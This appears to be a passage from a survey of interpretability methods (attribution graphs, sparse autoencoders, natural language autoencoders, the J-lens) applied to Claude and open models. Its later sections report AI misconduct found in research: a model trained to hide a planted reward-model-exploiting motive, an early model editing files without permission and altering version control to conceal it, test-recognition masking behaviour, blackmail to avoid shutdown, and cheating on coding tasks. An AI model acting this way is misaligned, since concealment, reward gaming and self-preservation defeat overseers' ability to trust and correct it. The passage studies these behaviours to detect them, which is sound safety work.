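*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In its introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have inferred Texas first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

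In the graph, Dallas latents activated Texas latents, and latents for the word "capital" activated others that promote saying the name of a capital. Together, these two paths promoted "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which may be a real shortcut in the model, though a cross-layer transcoder could also create such connections by skipping a step.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" latents made the model give answers that were not capitals. Each group of latents therefore had roughly the separate role the graph assigned it.

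Swapping latents is a more demanding test. The researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found the latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Suppressing latents can change an answer just by damaging the model, but damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had substituted. The substitution could still control the answer through a path the model doesn't normally use, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. The suppression results make that less likely, because they show that the Texas latents normally respond to Dallas. The researchers also substituted places that are not US states, some of which needed stronger edits, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the mechanism.

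Arora and colleagues traced 50 questions of this kind through the neurons of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, without a transcoder. They sorted the key neurons for Texas into six groups. The group for Dallas includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston. So this kind of analysis does not depend on Anthropic's dictionary or model.

Predictions from a graph can also be partly wrong. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit, 5, while another estimates the size of the sum, and together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the latents for the 9 should then have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The results were consistent with two separate paths but contradicted the detailed account of how the model computes the last digit.

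Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is good evidence of planning, since the edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

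### Success on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgment by the method's developers on prompts they chose themselves, so it doesn't show how often the method would work in ordinary use. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

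The measured quality of the transcoders was worse for Haiku than for the small research model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens for the transcoder | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many latents as the small model's but left almost twice as much unexplained. The models differ in more than size, and the smaller one never had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Still, the result fits the pattern for SAEs on the GPT-4 series and the Qwen3 models. Haiku's latents were also often more abstract than the small model's.

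Ameisen and colleagues tested on 20 prompts whether one latent's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of deleting the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. They also made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged over more layers, and larger dictionaries matched the original model slightly less well than smaller ones. A bigger transcoder that reconstructs activations better may therefore not explain long chains of computation more faithfully.

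Larger dictionaries also made it harder to find the same mechanism in different prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents in larger transcoders were active on fewer of the prompts. Leask and colleagues studied this splitting of latents in SAEs. Because of it, two graphs may show different latents that serve the same function.

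One alternative is to study the fixed connections between latents, which are the same for every prompt. But millions of latents share one residual stream, so many have strong connections even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found interpretable connections when they kept only latents active on addition problems, but they generally found the full set of connections hard to understand.

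For safety, the missed cases matter more than the successes. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their method on a model and found no problems, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance they would have missed a problem.

### Causes the graph cannot show

In some failures, the transcoder's errors hide how the model got from the prompt to its answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. They could see latents related to refusal just before the answer, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error. Errors have no incoming edges, so they could not trace the refusal back any further. A transcoder trained on ordinary text tends to have large errors on unusual text, which is a serious weakness for studying attacks on a model.

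The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although an answer can depend on a latent being inactive. In Haiku, latents for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. To understand why the model made something up, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents were off. A researcher can find these latents by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but only because they already suspect what to compare.

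Frozen attention patterns cause another kind of failure. Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer. This is correct but explains almost nothing, because it doesn't show why the model drew on that word and not another.

### Explaining attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. To decide how much a token draws on an earlier one, an attention head computes a score from the residual streams at both:

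$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k$$

The current token supplies x_q, the earlier one supplies x_k, and W_QK is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. An SAE can rewrite each activation as a sum of latent directions v, with strengths a at the current token and b at the earlier one. The score then becomes

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{terms for offsets and errors}$$

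Each term shows how much one pair of latents raised or lowered the score. With 200 active latents on each token, there are 40,000 pairs for a single head, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

For the Aunt Sally text, this revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attended to a title before a name and so copied over the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which led them to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from the calculation in 3 to 10 percent of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

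They also explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph connected the letter B to the answer B without showing why B was correct. The new analysis found "correct answer" latents on the text of option B, and heads that attended to them, especially when the context called for a choice. Moving these latents to another option changed the model's answer. The earlier work included a guess at this mechanism but no way to test it.

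An attention head's scores for all earlier tokens compete, so a full explanation also has to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by inspecting the results by hand. They had to change many heads at once, perhaps because other heads take over when one stops attending. They also switched from transcoders to SAEs at every layer, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. With SAEs, the MLP steps are no longer linear, so those parts of the explanation may hold only for the exact prompt. The method makes some previously useless graphs informative, but there are too few case studies to tell how far it raises the original success rate of a quarter.

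Researchers can also trace attention without a replacement model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only one run of the original model. The paper applies it to a standard task in which the model has to work out from a sentence who received something. Circuits for different languages shared some components, but the signals between those components were specific to each language. An explanation that holds for an English prompt may therefore need changes for its translation.

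### Counting characters on a curve

The most complete explanation of a behaviour in Haiku needed geometry as well as a list of latents. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Haiku receives tokens without information about their length. To break a line correctly, it has to count the characters already on the line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

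In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line.

The researchers first used only probes and edits to the activations, without a dictionary. They made little progress because they did not know what to look for. For example, they had not separated the current count from the line width, and they did not expect the model to represent the width only on the line breaks. They then used a dictionary of 10 million latents and an attribution graph, and found latents for the current position, the width and the space remaining. This supports the claim that dictionaries help people find things nobody thought to label, although the evidence is one team's account of its own project.

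Dozens of latents seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and the team could tell them apart only by testing them on prose it had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Ten of them tracked the number of characters so far in the line, each over a different range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Usually about two were active at once, which suggested that they marked points along a curve.

The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variation. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a straight line, even though a linear probe had predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

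The curve lets an attention head detect that the end of a line is near. If count i and width k were just numbers on a line, a head could only multiply them, and the product keeps growing without peaking where the two are close. Now suppose the model places each number on a circle, 2 degrees per character. A head can rotate the count by 10 degrees, or 5 characters, before comparing it with the width. Its score is then

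$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (i + 5 - k)\big)$$

which is highest when exactly 5 characters remain. With a width of 50, the score is 1 at a count of 45 and 0.64 at a count of 20. But at a count of 42 it is still 0.995, so one head on a plain circle would be far too imprecise. Haiku's curve bends through more dimensions, which separates nearby counts better, and several heads use different offsets. Together they give a fine estimate of the space left.

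Edits supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional space mainly hurt predictions where the next token was a line break, and changing the count within it changed whether the model broke the line. The team also found that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. They predicted that inserting it would disrupt the count, and it did, while most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a separate study of the same task, found that removing just three directions that contain the count sharply increased errors at every width tested.

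Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra difficulty of understanding a computation described only in latents. The ten counting latents describe the calculation accurately, but the curve makes it much easier to understand. Finding the curve took researchers a lot of time, and was possible because they could measure the true count at every token. Nobody can measure how deceptive an answer is that precisely, so the same approach would be much harder to use on the concepts that matter most for safety. Even for line breaks, the team did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles a next word made of several tokens.

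### Graphs for other models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open models. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model internals, later published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that process images, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit from each graph.

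The method needs much more computation as models and transcoders grow. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one high-end processor. Training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long. Large graphs also need a lot of memory, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential latents on each prompt.

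Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024, so the method's success rate of about a quarter on it doesn't reliably predict how well the method would work on the frontier models of 2026. The method also takes a lot of human time. Each graph explains a single token, and Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to see the overall picture when the method works. At that rate, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take at least 1,000 hours.

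## What feature-reading has found in deployed models, and how it compares with newer tools

Before releasing a model, it helps a developer to know whether the model has a hidden motive, whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, or why it sometimes does something strange. The developer rarely needs to know every step from a prompt to an answer, so an incomplete dictionary can still help if it reveals things that methods requiring less effort would miss. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used SAEs for this purpose, and in 2026 Anthropic published two tools that do some of the same work without a dictionary.

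### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes causes it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to look for its cause in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

The researchers trained the SAE on activations from the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and then tested which latents could steer the original chat model towards misalignment. The most effective was latent 10, which they called the "toxic persona" latent. In the pretraining text, it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In a public collection of real chats, it fires on jailbreaks, especially ones that tell the assistant to become a different character.

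This is one of the best examples of developers learning something new from an SAE. It suggests why narrow training has such broad effects, since a model that has learned to answer like a villain will do so on any subject. Developers could also have found a steering direction by taking the difference between the two models' average activations, but they would not have had example texts to show what it represents.

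Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on GPT-4o because its weights are private, but they have found similar latents in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues compared latents before and after harmful fine-tuning in four open-weight models. The fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering with single latents made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

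### A planted motive

Nobody knows the motives of a commercial model, so a test of auditing tools needs a model whose motive the experimenters planted. In 2025, Anthropic researchers, including Sam Marks, built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it in an auditing game, in which teams with different kinds of access tried to discover what was wrong with it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the biases were planted. The training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, and another was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To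 win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting what it has learned about reward models, and not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in every recipe.

Anthropic later gave the auditor's job to AI agents. They could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. This makes the SAE's success less impressive, because it may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents, and a developer who has those documents could search them directly. Real misalignment may also come from a few rare documents or from no particular document.

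### Features in the system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on the model's internals, which covers large-scale monitoring during reinforcement learning and the representations behind destructive actions. Anthropic used similar methods for Claude Opus 4.7.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos card, says that Anthropic trained the SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers labelled some of the SAE's latents "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To judge which latents mattered for an action, they used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each latent would change the output.

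These latents were useful for interpreting misbehaviour that people had already noticed. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, early versions of the model tried to hide rule-breaking in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions during internal testing. In one case, the model found a way to edit files without permission, then altered the version-control system to keep the edits out of its history. Latents for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during the reasoning behind such actions. This makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation, but anyone reading the transcript would already suspect concealment. A latent with that label could also fire when a model is only reasoning about what concealment would look like.

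Monitoring during training makes better use of SAEs. *Section 4b*, from the same third-party summary, describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts and tracked latents for deception, distress, recognition of tests, and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). An SAE needs little computation per token, so it can scan far more text than people can read. To judge the monitor, readers need to know how many flagged transcripts contained a real problem and how many problems it missed. They need the same figures for a linear probe, because probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests on open models. Outsiders can't produce these figures because they have neither the model's weights nor its dictionary.

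### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary text instead of a list of latents. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error

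$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns in the usual way from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

A copy of the model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input, so its descriptions are nonsense at first. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each activation. After this training, the NLAs explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raised the figure to between 60 and 80 percent. The best NLAs thus reconstruct activations about as well as some of the SAEs described earlier, though the models and layers differ too much for a close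 comparison.

The team trained NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus explained less of the variance than the other two but did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained useful information. The training budgets differed, so these results do not establish a trend with model size.

### False descriptions that still reconstruct well

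A fluent description can be false and still lead to an accurate reconstruction. As a made-up example, suppose a passage about Korean court politics names no king and has the activation (1, 0.3), where the first number represents Korean history and the second royal politics. If the verbaliser writes only "Korean history", the reconstructor might produce (1, 0.1), for a squared error of 0.04. If the verbaliser adds that the passage names a particular king, the reconstructor might produce (1, 0.25), which reduces the error to 0.0025. Training would then reward the false claim because it correctly indicates that the passage is about royal politics.

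Something like this seems to happen in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the descriptions' claims about the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the topic hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were noisy, so reconstruction error is a weak guide to whether any single claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

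Another worry is that the two models might develop a private code, in which words mean something different to the reconstructor than to a human reader. The researchers tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that it depends mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

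The harder problem is that the verbaliser can reason. If it receives an activation that represents a suspicious file name, it could infer that the model is planning something and describe a plan that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe or an SAE is much less able to add content in this way. The team therefore gives more weight to themes that recur over several tokens, and looks for other evidence before trusting a description. It tested this rule only on claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself, unlike claims about the model's silent reasoning.

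Researchers can partly check a description by editing it. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of the couplet about a rabbit from the earlier study of planning. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, so the description contained something that affects the rhyme. But when the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change. The reconstruction may have been too imprecise, or the plan may have been stored partly elsewhere.

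### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

The most convincing practical result is the diagnosis of a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. On one such prompt, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the text gave any reasonable clue. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language. They searched the training data and found prompts translated into English and paired with answers in the original language. The Qwen team had used SAE latents to suppress a similar problem, while the NLA helped Anthropic find the cause. Anyone with access to the data can check that the faulty examples exist, whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

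In another case, a calculator was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only when the model was writing the answer, so the team did not interpret this as a plan to deceive. An attribution graph built from SAE latents supported the explanation that Opus had already worked out the answer. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem, and it influenced the answer more than a latent for the tool's 92.

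A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in ordinary use, so developers want to know when a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of whether Opus would take destructive actions while coding, although Opus never mentioned a test in its answers. The figure was 26 percent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent for ordinary conversations.

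These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. If 0.5 percent of descriptions did so by mistake, about 22 percent of transcripts would count, since 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that such mistakes are rare there, but they may be more common on text that looks like an exam. The researchers counted a description that mentioned a "GPQA-style question", after a benchmark of difficult science questions, but a model can recognise a benchmark's style without representing that its developers are checking its behaviour.

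Other experiments support the comparison better than they support the exact percentages. When the team steered Opus towards or away from recognising tests, the rate in the descriptions rose or fell as expected. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven tests. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. In a blackmail scenario, it missed much of the recognition that was explicit in the model's own text, partly because the randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

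Outsiders can try the method on open models, using code and trained NLAs that Anthropic released, and Neuronpedia (2026) hosts a public demonstration. Outsiders cannot check the results on Opus itself, and one of those results seems fragile. In that experiment, a hidden instruction made Opus give even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, but the effect depended on small details of the setup and did not appear through the public interface.

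### The auditing game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested NLAs on the model with the planted motive. The auditor, an agent built from Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools, including an NLA, an SAE and a search of the training data. This time, neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on any documents about the invented study.

Without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual symptoms, such as chocolate in recipes, but agents found none for the idea of exploiting reward models. In a typical successful attempt, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and then read NLA descriptions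 in which this appeared as a known bias of reward models.

A success rate of 12 percent is still low, although an auditor can try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one success, compared with 26 percent at a success rate of 3 percent. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and in a real audit the auditor would have to decide which one to believe without a known answer to check them against.

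The comparison also favoured the NLA because its verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model and had already learned about the invented study, while the SAE had to learn everything from activations on ordinary text. The verbaliser could have recognised chocolate in an activation and supplied the connection to reward models from what it had already learned. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the secret is part of what the model learned. But it makes the NLA's wins weaker evidence that the motive was present in the activation.

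NLAs trained later in the network mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. NLAs also did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd behaviours. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they usually found the invented study almost immediately, with or without an NLA. NLAs therefore seem most valuable when an auditor doesn't know what to search for or has nothing to search. The target is a variant of a closed model, so outsiders cannot rerun this version of the game.

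### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published another alternative in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated the key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some other experiments.

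Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer at the same or a later token t′. It averages this effect over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

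W_U is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for each possible token. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging across contexts separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it on one prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of 100 contexts, and the score of "eight" by 3 in only one of them, a question about legs. The average effects are 1 for "spider" and 0.03 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

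The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can rebuild. About 25 directions are typically active at once. The J-space becomes meaningful about 38 percent of the way through the model and gives way to predictions of the next token at about 92 percent. Even between those points, it never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

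The J-space holds a small part of a concept's representation, but that part has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space, usually 6 or 7 percent of its variance, and the rest. When they swapped one concept for another using only the J-space part, the new answer was among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the rest at the same strength.

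The J-space also matters for some kinds of reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the J-space although it is in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the most active J-space directions throughout a text, multi-step reasoning nearly disappeared, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

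The J-lens shows a small but important part of the model's activity, while most of the processing happens elsewhere. Misbehaviour that has become automatic through training might not show up at all. The lens also has only one direction per token, so a concept such as prompt injection appears as a list of separate words, with nothing to show how they relate. In the first third of the model, these lists are mostly noise.

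The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, and Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, who added experiments partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful scrutiny of the theory, but not an independent test on Claude. Anthropic released code for the J-lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

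### Removing the recognition of a test

The J-lens provides a more direct test of whether Claude's good behaviour depends on recognising tests. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the prompt. The researchers then removed the directions for these words and similar ones, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran the scenario 180 times.

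The share of runs in which the model openly called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13, about 7 percent of runs. In the great majority of runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The edit may also have made the model worse at judging whether anything was false, because it removed directions for general words such as "experiment" and fragments such as "fals". Even so, the result is a good reason not to take a perfect score on this scenario at face value, and it agrees with earlier findings that recognising a test discourages misbehaviour.

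The researchers also applied the lens to the model with the planted motive. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on ordinary prompts, including a simple multiplication, and never appeared in a version without the motive. The method required no dictionary and no second language model. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor would have had to notice them among more common words such as "assistant" and "chat".

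Such words could mislead an auditor. In another experiment, a different model learned to cheat on coding tasks in two stages, first by training on invented documents about cheating and then through reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent after the first stage, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating, and became stronger after the second. They could therefore give early warning, but they do not by themselves show that a model has started to cheat.

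### Which jobs remain for SAEs

NLAs and the J-lens compete most directly with SAEs in helping people form a first idea of what is going on. The DeepMind team that gave SAEs a lower priority still recommended them for this kind of exploration. Anthropic's evidence suggests that NLAs are now the better choice for a short transcript, because they can express a whole thought and nobody has to work out what each latent means. But Anthropic invented NLAs, and the most direct comparison with SAEs used one unusual model.

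NLAs are much too slow to replace SAEs in monitoring. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. They think SAEs or probes might need little enough compute to run throughout a model's training. The J-lens also needs little compute once its matrices have been computed, and its directions do not depend on the random starting values that make two SAEs differ. But it covers far less of the activation than a good SAE does.

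SAEs also describe parts of a model that the newer tools leave out. Only a small fraction of SAE latents line up with the J-space, and the rest mostly concern things like syntax and bookkeeping. Attribution graphs need separate units whose effects on one another researchers can calculate, and the text an NLA produces does not provide them. In the rigged-calculator case, researchers got a possible explanation from the NLA and used SAE latents to help confirm it. SAEs may even do the J-lens's own task better. In some layers, the latents most closely aligned with the J-space affected the next MLP more strongly than the J-lens directions did, perhaps because a latent can represent a concept that has no single-token name.

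Anthropic is still working on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, a month after the NLA paper, includes preliminary work on a new variant called turn-averaged SAEs. The newer tools now do some of the exploratory work that once justified training a dictionary, but SAEs still have a role in monitoring, tracing causes and checking hypotheses from the other tools.

Nearly all the evidence on closed models comes from their developers, and outside interpretability companies are not always independent of them. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists Anthropic as an investor. A November 2026 report that Goodfire will work inside OpenAI is unconfirmed. This could give an outside team access to a frontier model's activations, but other researchers would still depend on what the two companies chose to publish.

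## What in frontier models remains unexplained

Sharkey and colleagues say people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. Attribution graphs come close to this for some short prompts, though they leave out attention patterns and errors. But frontier models also reason for thousands of tokens, go through long reinforcement learning, route tokens between experts and use tools for hours. Some can do things no small model can. Most of the evidence about how frontier models do all this comes from far smaller models.

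### Looking for latents that represent reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 is a large open model that reasons in writing before it answers. Researchers often study smaller models, such as R1-Distill-Llama-8B, that were trained to imitate its written reasoning, a process called distillation.

One way to look for "reasoning features" is to compare latents on worked solutions and on ordinary text, and keep the ones whose activity differs most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or only to words that tend to accompany it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the top 100 latents and inserted a few of the words that most activated each one into text that contained no reasoning.

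Between 45 and 90 percent of the latents became more active. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, these were 77 of the 100 latents chosen using maths solutions and 59 of the 100 chosen using general questions. The count includes small increases, so some of these latents may respond to more than single words. For each latent in a sample of the rest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 latents tested this way passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

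Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty is partly the cause. Suppose an activation has a component of strength 1 for the word "wait" and a reasoning component that also has length 1 but is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with strength 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.3, the standard penalty lowers every strength by 0.15 and sets anything smaller to zero. The "wait" latent keeps a strength of 0.85, but all 100 reasoning strengths become zero, even though the dictionary contains all the right directions.

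The test was demanding enough that latents for simpler concepts might also fail it. The researchers also cut their texts into 64-token pieces, which are too short to contain much of an argument. They acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents. Even so, a developer should not assume that a latent labelled "reasoning" or "self-correction" tracks more than a style of writing.

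### Which written steps matter

A reasoning model reads its own output, so each sentence it writes can affect everything after it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured these effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept only the continuations from before it in which the model wrote something with a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

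$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid \text{different sentence}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first heads towards 20, because each of the five digits takes four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero drops out. Suppose the model writes a sentence proposing to check the result, and 90 of 100 continuations then reach 19. If only 30 percent do so when it writes something else, and all the other answers are 20, the sentence's importance is

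$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03$$

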